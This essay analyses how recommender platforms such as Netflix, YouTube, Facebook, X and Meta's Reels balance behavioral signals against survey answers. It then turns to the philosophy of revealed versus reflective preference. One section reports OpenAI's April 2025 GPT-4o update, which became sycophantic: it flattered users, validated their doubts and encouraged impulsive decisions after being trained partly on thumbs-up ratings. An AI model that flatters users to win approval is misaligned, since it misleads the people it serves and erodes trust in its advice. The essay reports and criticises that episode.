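Ludwig and colleagues propose giving a small random sample of people extra information and suggestions to find out how far they are from their considered choice. People who have already reached it should be less likely to change their minds. A streaming service could try this by reminding some subscribers, as they browse, why they saved a particular documentary. If many of them changed their choice, their usual choices would be poor evidence of what they want.

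The test needs no survey, but someone still has to decide what information to give, and a persuasive reminder could move people away from their considered choice as easily as toward it. The test also works best for mistakes caused by ignorance or inattention. If the subscriber picked the comedy knowing what the documentary was and why she had saved it, a reminder would change nothing, and she might still wish on Friday that she had watched the documentary.

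## Why have platforms moved between behavior data and stated ratings?

Netflix, YouTube, Facebook and X had to choose what to rank by without a reliable way to infer what people want on reflection, and all four have changed their choice at least once. YouTube and Facebook both added survey answers to formulas built on behavior. They therefore don't fit the common account that platforms used to ask people what they liked and now just track what they do, though that account does fit Netflix up to 2017.

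The companies explained most of these changes in blog posts and press briefings. Facebook's case is the best documented because employees leaked internal memos in 2020 and 2021, so we can compare the company's public reasons with what its staff wrote.

### Netflix's stars and thumbs

Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice president of product, told reporters in March 2017 that the company relied completely on members' star ratings when it began personalizing its service. Variety reports that Netflix once had over 10 billion ratings and that more than half of its members had rated more than 50 titles. But Netflix came to see stars as less relevant than other signals and gave them less weight. Yellin said this was because what members do, which he called the "implicit signal", matters more.

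In April 2017 Netflix replaced its star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix said in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that many members misunderstood the stars. Star ratings on shopping and review sites go into a public average, so people thought they were reviewing a film for others when they were training their own recommendations. This could easily distort the ratings, since someone who thinks she is writing a review may give a documentary five stars because it is important, even if she doesn't want another one.

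Netflix tested thumbs in place of five-star ratings on hundreds of thousands of new members, while others kept the stars. After a few months, the members with thumbs had logged over 200% more ratings, or about three times as many, according to The Verge's *Netflix is ditching five-star ratings in favor of a thumbs-up*. If members spread their answers evenly, a choice among five stars would carry about 2.3 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and a thumb would carry 1. Three thumbs would then carry 3 bits, a modest gain over one star rating. The gain would be larger if the extra ratings came from members who had never rated anything. Netflix did not say whether the thumbs improved its recommendations or kept more people subscribed.

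In 2017 Netflix collected more stated signals but relied on them less. It replaced the star rating beside each title with a "% Match" score, which it said was based "solely" on viewing habits and behavior. Netflix said in the same announcement that thumbs and old star ratings would still shape suggestions, so either the match score and the suggestions used different evidence, or Netflix counted a thumb as behavior.

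In early 2025, LADbible quoted Netflix users who wanted star ratings back because the yes-or-no thumbs didn't let them rate a film as middling. Netflix now uses thumbs alongside trailer views and saves to My List.

### Yellin's documentary and comedy

At the 2017 briefing, Yellin asked reporters to imagine a member who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but would watch the Sandler film "10 times more frequently". He asked which was the more powerful evidence and said, "What you do versus what you say you like are different things." Tubefilter (2017), a news site about online video, repeated the comparison when the thumbs launched.

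The figure of ten is an executive's illustration, and reports of the briefing give no data behind it. Variety reports that Netflix had noticed the pattern among its users but gives no ratio, so the direction of the gap may come from real records, though its size probably doesn't. In the Quickflix study, the nearest published evidence, the difference between worthy and tempting films was real but small.

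Even if we accept the numbers, the two signals need not conflict. Suppose stars measure how much the member enjoys one viewing. If she watches the documentary once and the comedy ten times, she gets 5 units of enjoyment from the documentary and 30 from the comedy. Her ratings and her viewing are both accurate. Netflix would be right to offer her more comedies, but it shouldn't conclude that she misreported her tastes.

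Viewing counts can also be misleading. One reader who commented on Variety's report said he would play "fluff" in the background on repeat but watch something good only once, with full attention. His record would look like that of Yellin's imaginary member. What people watch also depends on what Netflix shows them. If the home page showed the comedy ten times as often, a tenfold difference in viewing could reflect placement rather than her taste.

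Yellin's question has a clear answer if the aim is to predict what a member will play tonight, because past viewing predicts future viewing better than ratings do. The answer is not clear if the aim is to find what she would miss. Netflix could test that by giving some members more of the titles they had rated highly and seeing whether they stayed subscribed longer, but neither The Verge nor Variety reports such a result.

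### YouTube's watch time and surveys

In 2012, YouTube added a second behavioral signal, watch time, to the clicks it already used to rank videos. Viewers click before they have seen the video, so a click is evidence that the title and thumbnail attracted them, and ranking by clicks rewards a misleading thumbnail as much as a good video. Adding watch time corrected part of this problem.

Watch time has a similar weakness. A viewer may watch a long video to the end because she hopes it will answer the question in its title. YouTube therefore began asking samples of viewers what they thought of particular videos. A 2019 paper by YouTube researchers described a neural network that predicts survey answers for use in ranking. In 2021, Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, wrote that the company had trained a model on the survey responses "to predict potential survey responses for everyone".

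YouTube published the effect of adding watch time, at least in outline, and of demoting tabloid-style videos. But Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether using survey answers in ranking helps retention at any platform. Several platforms did tell them privately that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention. YouTube says it uses surveys because it wants viewers to be satisfied, which is plausible, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of how much difference the surveys make.

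### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Before its best-known change, Facebook was already using stated preferences from surveys to check a feed ranking built largely on behavior. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes how thousands of people rated their feeds every day and some chose between two stories that could have appeared there. If someone picked the story that the ranking formula would have placed lower, Facebook treated this as a sign that the formula needed work.

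In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He cited research that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall.

Staff gave a second reason in their memos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people were posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, and a data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". Both reasons may have been sincere. One employee gave both in an internal training video, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not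 to turn its users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

Despite its name, MSI was a behavioral measure. Facebook scored its success with points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or an RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Sympathetic and contemptuous comments were scored the same way. One BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of these counted as significant, they would have been worth 480,000 likes before the multipliers.

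In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved, as the company had hoped. The effect on users' opinions is less clear. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. Yet in a 2018 comparison with a holdback group, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, which Zuckerberg had promised would improve.

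These results are compatible if publishers changed what they posted. People in the holdback group had the old formula but saw posts from the same publishers and political parties as everyone else. If those posts became angrier to earn comments, everyone's feed could get worse while the difference between the groups stayed small. There is some evidence that this happened. Facebook researchers reported in 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change in formula. Parties have reasons to blame the algorithm for their tone, but Facebook heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

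Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares. The formula ranked a post higher if it was likely to collect comments and shares as users reshared it, a factor staff called "downstream MSI". In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this effect for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that doing so limited false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing fixes, wanted to extend the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

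Facebook publicly defended the 2018 change by saying that research had driven it. In a memo about the expected press coverage, the company also argued that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where people use social media heavily. That is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint from Facebook's own staff that a formula built on comments and reshares was rewarding posts that made people angry.

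### "Good for the world"

Facebook then gave surveys a larger role in ranking. Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin said in a 2020 update to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) that the company was combining surveys with hides and reports to predict which posts a person would not want to see. Facebook also tested a prediction of whether users would call a post "worth your time". Cunningham and colleagues report that using this prediction to rank political content cut views of misinformation by 12% over 15 days.

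Facebook also asked users whether a post was "good for the world" or "bad for the world". An internal analysis found that the most widely seen posts, especially those in the top 1 or 2% by reach, were rated bad more often, and good less often, than the average post. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook used the answers to train a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world. It moved those posts down in the feed in experiments it called "P(Bad for the World)".

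The model reduced the objectionable content people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its summary. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, each less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

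In terms of the toy ranking, the team raised *w*, the weight on the stated signal, saw visits fall, and chose a weaker setting. The survey answers could change what people saw as long as people kept visiting as often. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, and it is consistent with the experiments, where the measure that fell was the number of visits, and this drop gave the team a reason to look for another version.

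As with the 2020 feed experiments, the drop doesn't show whether users lost something they valued, and the summary that Roose and colleagues quote doesn't mention asking them about this.

"Good for the world" is an odd measure of preference because it asks people to judge a post's effect on everyone. Someone may thoroughly enjoy a celebrity scandal and still think the world would be better without it. If Facebook demotes the scandal, it is acting on that person's views about society, which may differ from both their impulse and their considered preference for their own feed. A platform might have good reasons to do this, but it shouldn't describe the result as showing people what they want.

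Facebook probably didn't choose the wording neutrally. Former employees have said that the company picked this question because its answers matched other measures of misinformation, and an internal document describes the question's purpose as supporting "demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants said a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. The finding about high-reach posts is still informative, because Facebook asked users the same question about popular and less popular posts, but it is weaker evidence that users independently asked for the demotions.

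After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook was criticized for how protesters had used it to organize. It began a wider effort to show less politics, and Hagey and Horwitz say user surveys prompted that effort. That year it stopped ranking political posts higher when it predicted they would get comments or shares. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive topics like politics, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. This is one of the few cases where a company publicly gave up some of its behavioral signals, and it did so only for a single category of content.

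*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares the Facebook pages of 40 news organizations with 21 other pages and finds that reactions to news fell by 78% from 2021 to 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. Reactions to news increased again after Meta ended its policy in 2025. The timing suggests that Facebook's ranking caused most of the fall, though reactions only indirectly measure how many people saw a post. Surveys can't explain the whole fall, because someone who answers "I want less politics" hasn't said how much less, or whether they want less ordinary news too.

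### X and "unregretted" time

Since buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk has said several times that the company should maximize "unregretted" user time. The word implies that he distinguishes between time people spend and time they are glad to have spent. The most direct way to measure regret is to ask people afterwards, but the description X published in May 2026 lists fifteen predicted actions, and none of them is a survey answer.

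X first published ranking code in 2023 and, according to Social Media Today, didn't update it until January 2026. Researchers told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that the January code wasn't transparent enough for them to understand how X works. In August 2026, X published a much larger release that includes the weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It still withholds the systems that use its AI model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

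One blog analysis, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions in X's new code, each multiplied by its own weight. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the link to a post 20. Predicted viewing time has a weight of 0.004, so if X measures it in seconds, two minutes of viewing adds about as much as a like. X updates these weights, so they may have changed since.

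The formula does contain stated signals, nearly all of them negative. Pressing "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting a post has a weight of −234. A predicted 1% chance that a user will press "not interested" lowers a post's score by 0.43, enough to cancel an 86% chance that she will like it. A post that X expects many people to block or report will therefore rank low.

Like Twitter's "See less often" button, these capture annoyance better than regret. Someone who replies twice to an argument about immigration and later wishes she had gone to bed may never press any of them. X would still have her replies, and it weights a predicted reply ten times as heavily as a predicted like. That ratio is lower than the one of up to 27 in Twitter's 2023 document, but Epstein and colleagues found that replies were the action that matched people's values worst. If the aim is "unregretted"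 use, weighting replies heavily is a doubtful way to pursue it.

The latest change is again toward behavior data. On October 20, 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that X was moving away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies, and toward newer models that predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end. These may well be better signals than a reply written in anger. But Musk's evidence of progress was a chart of users' active seconds, which includes time they regretted spending.

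Outsiders also can't check which version of the code produces X's live feed, or with what data, as readers on the technology discussion site Slashdot pointed out, although X let external researchers examine the code before the August release. The weights are best treated as X's statement of what it values. They are more specific than Musk's slogan, but believing them requires just as much trust in the company.

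### Growth, criticism and advertisers

Growth is the most consistent influence in the Facebook documents. It was one reason Facebook adopted MSI, and concern for growth limited the fixes to MSI and determined which version of the "bad for the world" model Facebook launched. In 2021, Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against addictive technology, told a Senate hearing that Facebook judged its teams by measures such as sessions and weekly active users, and that it had abandoned a brief experiment with goals for social impact. When asked in writing to list the measures, Facebook (2021) began its reply by saying its process aimed at "building the best app over the long term". The account of the abandoned experiment comes from Harris's own testimony, but his point about sessions fits what happened to the 2020 model.

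Public criticism seems to have influenced when Facebook acted more than which signals it chose. The MSI announcement followed a year of questions about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the retreat from political content followed the Capitol attack. In each case, staff already had evidence of a problem, first from declining comments in 2017 and then from complaints about angry reshares from 2018 onward.

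Advertising may partly explain why platforms favor behavior data, since more visits mean more advertisements, and advertising supplied nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in the year before Hagey and Horwitz wrote. Subscription services also need people to come back, and Netflix, which sold no advertising in 2017, still decided that viewing was worth more than ratings. Advertisers may also push platforms toward stated signals and quality measures, because they dislike appearing next to posts that users find offensive. Cunningham and colleagues list satisfying advertisers among the reasons platforms care about quality.

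Behavior data's great advantage was that platforms get it from everyone for free, but predicted survey answers have narrowed that advantage. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were already using surveys this way. Meta was still developing survey models for Facebook's short videos in 2026.

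## How do survey answers enter a ranking system, and how far can they be trusted?

In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey model for Facebook's short videos in enough detail to follow one answer from a viewer's screen to the ranking formula.

### One answer at Facebook Reels

Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and shows a single question in the feed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

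Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, so Meta first gives extra weight to answers from people who seldom respond. It then reduces the scale to two values, which makes the answers easier to model and removes some of the random variation in how people use the numbers. His 4 probably becomes a yes, though Meta doesn't say what the cutoff is.

The yes then becomes a training example. The main ranking model has already predicted how likely this man was to respond to the video in various ways, such as liking or sharing it. Meta trains a much smaller model that takes those predictions as inputs, along with some other facts about the user and the video, and learns which combinations go with a yes. The small model can estimate the probability of a yes for any user and any video, including users who have never seen the survey.

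That probability is a new input to the ranking formula. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and videos with low predicted interest move down. Meta also uses the model at an earlier stage to update its profile of each user's interests, so that more videos matching those interests reach the final ranking. TikTok has a similar system. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that multiplies each predicted survey answer by its own weight and adds the result to the scores for likes, shares and follows, as in the toy ranking of the documentary and the comedy.

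The man's answer has little direct effect on his own feed. Mostly it changes, very slightly, how the system interprets the behavior of people like him, so thousands of answers a day can affect the ranking for everyone. This makes the survey less useful for finding interests that people haven't yet shown in their behavior. The small model might learn that a long watch without a share is weaker evidence of interest than it seemed, but it has much less evidence about a woman who would love astronomy videos and has never come across one.

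### What Meta's figures show

Meta checked the model's predictions against people's answers and compared the results with those of the rules it had previously used to guess their interests. *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that were right. *Precision* is the share of videos labeled a match that users also called a match, and *recall* is the share of users' matches that the system found.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
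|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Implied labels per 1,000 videos | 369, of which 178 right | 411, of which 260 right |

The last row is calculated from the other three. Both columns imply that users said about 39% of the videos matched their interests. A system that labeled every video "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. The new model is clearly better than those rules, but they were a weak baseline.

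The 48.3% is the precision Meta reports for its "previous interest heuristics", meaning its earlier rules of thumb. It doesn't show that people are interested in only half of what they watch or like. Meta doesn't publish a figure for likes or watch time alone, or for the full ranking model.

Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. If the 5.4% is a relative change and about 39 in 100 answers were high before, about 41 in 100 were high afterwards.

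The survey results are partly circular. Meta trained the model to predict survey answers, ranked videos by those predictions, and then used survey answers to measure the result. Ratings should rise unless the predictions are useless, so the increase confirms that the model works on live feeds, but not that the survey asked a good question. The rise in engagement is more independent evidence because it wasn't guaranteed. Facebook's earlier "bad for the world" model had reduced visits. Meta also says that people came back more, but not by how much.

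Answers to "match your interests" are easier to reconcile with engagement than answers to "bad for the world". Meta reports that feeds now contain more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, which is an improvement for anyone with unusual tastes. But the answers don't show whether people endorse the interests being measured. The Netflix subscriber could truthfully say that her Thursday comedy matched her interests a great deal, and someone trying to stop watching gambling videos could say the same about those.

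### Asking people whether they will come back

Another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) asked people who had just seen a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". For their 2026 conference paper, *Retentive Relevance*, they collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they also collected 58,872 answers to the question about interests and 76,263 to "Was this video worth your time?"

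The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a token number of videos. Their baseline model used 28 days of the person's history, that day's activity, what the person did with the video, and some demographic data, and it was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%. Adding the answer about interests gave 78.2% and adding "worth your time" gave 78.0%, neither a statistically significant change.

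The new question also helped predict whether people with little history would return. Between one such person who returned and one who didn't, the baseline model ranked the returner higher 63% of the time, and adding the answer raised this to 70%. Answering "very likely" added 8.3 points to their predicted chance of return, more than any like, share or comment did. The answers also overlapped very little with the engagement signals.

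That is a surprisingly strong result for one question about one video. Someone might answer "very likely" because she opens the app every morning, whatever she thought of the video. The baseline already included her history, so habit can't easily explain the whole gain. Habit could explain more of the gain among people with little history, whose answers may partly reflect a general plan to use the app.

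Bakhshi and colleagues turned the answers into a ranking signal much as the Reels team did, except that they dropped neutral answers. They boosted a video when the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76 and demoted it when the probability was below 0.38. They chose the lower threshold so that 60% of the demoted videos would be ones the user really wouldn't return for, which means that up to 40% of demotions were mistakes.

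In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. At that rate, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about 11 months. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Complaints fell the most, with reports down 1.4% and uses of "not interested" down 2.6%. Even a tiny rise in sessions can be worth a lot to a company with a huge number of users, but the model seems to have been much better at removing annoying videos than at bringing people back.

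Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that predicting whether users return the next day and running a two-week test can't establish long-run value. A longer test could give a different result, as in Facebook's experiment with quality terms, where the result at one month had reversed by two years.

The question has a more basic limit as a guide to considered preferences, because it asks people to predict their behavior. Someone who expects to come back for videos she wishes she could stop watching should answer "very likely", and that accurate answer would push more of those videos into her feed.

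### Who answers

Platforms get very few survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. Li and colleagues train a separate part of their ranking model on the answers alone, so that the much larger amount of behavioral data doesn't drown them out. They then adjust the main model to agree more closely with that part about which of two videos is more satisfying.

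The few people who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a 2020 study of a large recommender at Google, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues report that users answered about 2% of surveys and that satisfied users answered more often. Most answers were therefore positive.

Google, TikTok and Meta all try to correct for uneven response rates by weighting the answers. Google and TikTok predict how likely each person is to answer and divide by that probability, so an answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts three times as much as one from someone with a 3% chance. Suppose a platform sends surveys to 5,000 frequent users, 80% of whom are satisfied, and 5,000 occasional users, 40% of whom are satisfied. The true average is 60%. If 3% of the frequent users answer, the platform gets 150 answers,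 120 of them satisfied. If 1% of the occasional users answer, it gets 50 answers, 20 of them satisfied. The raw average is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Counting each occasional user's answer three times gives 180 out of 300, the correct 60%.

This works because the platform can see who is an occasional user. Now suppose that satisfied occasional users are also twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. About 29 of the 50 answers will then come from satisfied users, and the weighted average will be 69%. The platform can't see this second difference, because it doesn't know how the people who ignored the survey felt. Information about the video and the situation can make up for some of this missing information, but probably not all.

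Weighting still seems to help. In Google's live test, unsatisfying engagement fell most among people who answered surveys least often and rose slightly among those who answered most. We would expect this pattern if the unweighted model had favored people who answer surveys over those who don't. At TikTok, the weighted model predicted answers better than the unweighted one, including among users reluctant to respond.

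Platforms also differ in which videos they ask about. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it collects few answers about videos that people abandon at once. Li and colleagues reasonably want answers based on a meaningful viewing experience, but the resulting sample makes the recommender look better. Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed people about skipped videos as well as watched ones.

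Uneven response also causes problems when a company uses surveys to judge an experiment. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that answering is optional in both the treatment and control groups, so a new ranking can change who responds as well as how they feel. If pleased users become more willing to answer, the average rises even when nobody is more satisfied. Kuaishou's week-long test may be an example: the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.5% to 0.9%, but a measure that seems to track the response rate also rose by about 1.6%. TikTok applies its response weights to experiment results as well as to training, which should reduce the problem.

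Defenders of surveys can reply that behavior data are even less representative of users. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement, and that some people use controls far more than others. People can also game likes and reports by submitting them in large numbers, which is hard to do with a survey shown at random, and the keenest users can't volunteer for such a survey.

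The advantage of a random survey depends on what the platform samples. Meta picks sessions at random, so someone with ten sessions a day is ten times as likely to see the question as someone with one. Meta says its weights correct for sampling as well as for non-response. Without the sampling correction, most answers would come from heavy users, though they would be about a random selection of what those users saw.

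### What an answer is worth

Even a well-chosen sample gives only rough predictions about individuals. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If people would say yes to half of all videos, and the model sorted the videos into a better half and a worse half, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that people say yes to 60% of the better half and 40% of the worse half. This is useful to a company that ranks billions of videos, but any single prediction will often be wrong. Some platforms do better. Meta's published figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 for its yes-or-no labels. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects, such as cats, than for others, such as politics.

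Part of the error may come from the answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that TikTok users may respond at random, and leave the problem to future work. If a fifth of people tapped yes or no at random, a correlation of 0.25 would fall to 0.2. Random taps weaken the signal without favoring any kind of video. But if people in a hurry tap the first button, and that button is "satisfied", their taps will raise every score. Bakhshi and colleagues varied the order of the options to prevent this.

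Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers considerably. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and when asked whether it would make other people angry. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions, which ask about other people, because respondents tend to give flattering answers about themselves. Someone may not want to admit that a post made her angry but will readily say that it would anger others. The indirect question avoids some of this embarrassment, but it also asks about different people, and the platform can't easily tell how much each of these contributes to the difference in answers.

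Participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low standard that most watchable videos meet. YouTube dealt with this by using more of the scale for positive answers. One of its surveys offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

When survey answers cluster at the top of the scale, the cutoff a company uses to convert them to yes or no can decide which video wins. Suppose half of viewers give a documentary 5 and the other half give it 3, while 80% give a comedy 4 and the rest give it 3. The averages are close, at 4.0 for the documentary and 3.8 for the comedy. The comedy wins by 80% to 50% if yes means 4 or 5, but the documentary wins by 50% to 0% if yes means only 5. An engineer may have chosen the cutoff because it made the model easier to train.

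Answers that flatter the respondent are a particular worry because they alone could produce a gap between stated and behavioral signals. A viewer may call a documentary worth her time because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches documentaries. Li and colleagues offer some reassurance. They found that Kuaishou's users were more active than usual on videos they called satisfying and less active on videos they called dissatisfying, so the answers evidently aren't just self-flattery.

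Platforms survey people to learn what their behavior doesn't show. If survey answers match behavior nearly everywhere, that suggests people are answering sensibly, but it gives little reason to prefer either signal in the few places where they disagree. Checking surveys against behavior therefore works best for the videos where the platform least needed a survey. A better check would be to ask the same people about the same videos a week later and see whether their answers change. None of these studies reports doing this.

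### Choosing the question

A company can also get the answers it wants by choosing what to ask, as Facebook seems to have done with "good for the world". Retention can influence that choice too. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions by how well they predicted whether users would return the next day, and "worth your time" added nothing to the prediction.

This could mean that people answer the "worth your time" question carelessly, or that they answer it well but return for other reasons, such as habit or boredom. In the second case, "worth your time" is the most informative of the three questions for learning when people come back for things they don't value, but a company that keeps only the questions that predict return will discard it.

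The questions that survive this process help predict behavior. By answering one, a person with no history can tell the platform in a second what it would otherwise take weeks to learn. Bakhshi and colleagues provide evidence that a model more accurately predicts who will return when it has people's answers as well as their behavior. They also describe user feedback as a step toward systems "better aligned with users' stated interests and values", but their question asked about neither interests nor values, so their evidence does not extend to that claim.

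There is a fair argument for selecting questions by their link to retention. Coming back to a platform takes more time than answering a survey, so requiring this link helps screen out questions that merely collect worthy-sounding answers. It also gives a company a reason to keep using surveys after the people who championed them have left. However, a signal chosen because it agrees with retention can do little to correct retention when retention is misleading.

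### Thumbs up in ChatGPT

Explicit approval can be a misleading signal even when it is sincere. In a well-documented case from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because its answers had become flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

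OpenAI trains the model partly by scoring its answers and making higher-scoring answers more likely. The score is a weighted combination of several signals, much as a ranking formula combines several predictions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, and that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

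The tests before launch also relied on approval. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

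A thumbs-up is a stated signal, and the users who gave it probably meant it. Someone who asks whether to quit her job and gets warm encouragement may be pleased with that answer. But she rated only that reply, and had no way to say whether she wanted an adviser who would encourage her whatever she proposed. A better-worded survey right after the reply might well have had the same result. What users would have said on reflection is partly a guess, because OpenAI based its verdict on its own standards for the model and two days of early feedback. It doesn't report asking the people who gave a thumbs-up whether they still agreed with their rating.

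## Is the impulse or the intention the person's real preference?

OpenAI could have asked the people who gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up whether they still agreed with their rating. If half had changed their minds, the company would have had two sincere answers from each of those people and still needed a reason to prefer the later one. Designers of recommender systems face the same problem when someone's plan and choice disagree, however good their data are.

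Suppose Netflix knew everything about the subscriber who saved the documentary. She saved it on Sunday, meaning to watch it. On Thursday she remembered her plan, compared the two films and picked the comedy. She enjoyed it, but on Friday she slightly wished she had watched the documentary. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about which film she really preferred. Some economists would look at what she chose, while some philosophers would ask what she endorses on reflection. Others think that neither film was more truly her preference, or that the answer depends on how each film would have felt to watch.

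### What she chose

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy at given prices, without assuming anything about their minds. His approach became known as revealed preference. On Thursday both films were on the subscriber's screen at no extra cost, and she played the comedy, so by this standard she preferred it.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two reasons for judging people's welfare by their choices. One is that people have objectives and their choices reveal them. The other is that choices should guide us simply because they are choices, whatever lies behind them. The difference matters to a recommender. If choices are evidence of people's objectives, they can mislead, as when a guest eats potato chips without noticing. If welfare just means getting what one chooses, choices cannot mislead in this way. Bernheim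 traces the second view to the origins of revealed preference.

Economists also trust choices more than words because people give up nothing by talking. Playing the comedy used up the subscriber's evening, while saving the documentary took one click. But this argument favors any signal that requires giving something up, whether it comes on Thursday or Sunday. If she had paid $5 on Sunday to rent the documentary, or invited a friend over to watch it, the same argument would support her plan.

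A skeptic might also doubt that she ever thought the documentary was the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* raises this doubt about anyone who freely does what he supposedly judges to be worse. Perhaps he thinks his choice is better for him, and only believes that most people would disagree. Some people probably do have films on their watch lists that they only believe others would call better. Still, the subscriber's Friday regret would be odd if she had never thought the documentary was better for her.

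Amartya Sen (1977) made a broader objection in *Rational Fools*. If economists define a person's interests by her choices, she will seem to pursue her interests in everything she does, unless her choices are inconsistent. In a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, he complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarize what she thinks should be done and describe what she does. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks. One ordering can't do them all for the subscriber, because she chose the comedy on Thursday although she thought she should watch the documentary.

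Sen's objection shows that Netflix can't infer "the comedy was better for her" from "she watched the comedy" just by using the word "preference" for both. It doesn't show that Netflix should recommend the documentary. Someone who thinks people's choices determine their real preferences can accept the objection and still say that a company shouldn't judge what is better for her. A recommender built on that view would rank by what people choose, give survey answers no weight, and count a save only as far as it predicts viewing.

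### What she thinks on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills. In passages quoted in Pomona College's course notes, he says that animals also have desires and make choices, but that forming "second-order desires" seems to be characteristic of humans. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a *first-order desire* as a desire to do something, and a person's *will* as the desire that succeeds in producing action. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. A *wanton* has no second-order volitions and so doesn't care which desire moves her.

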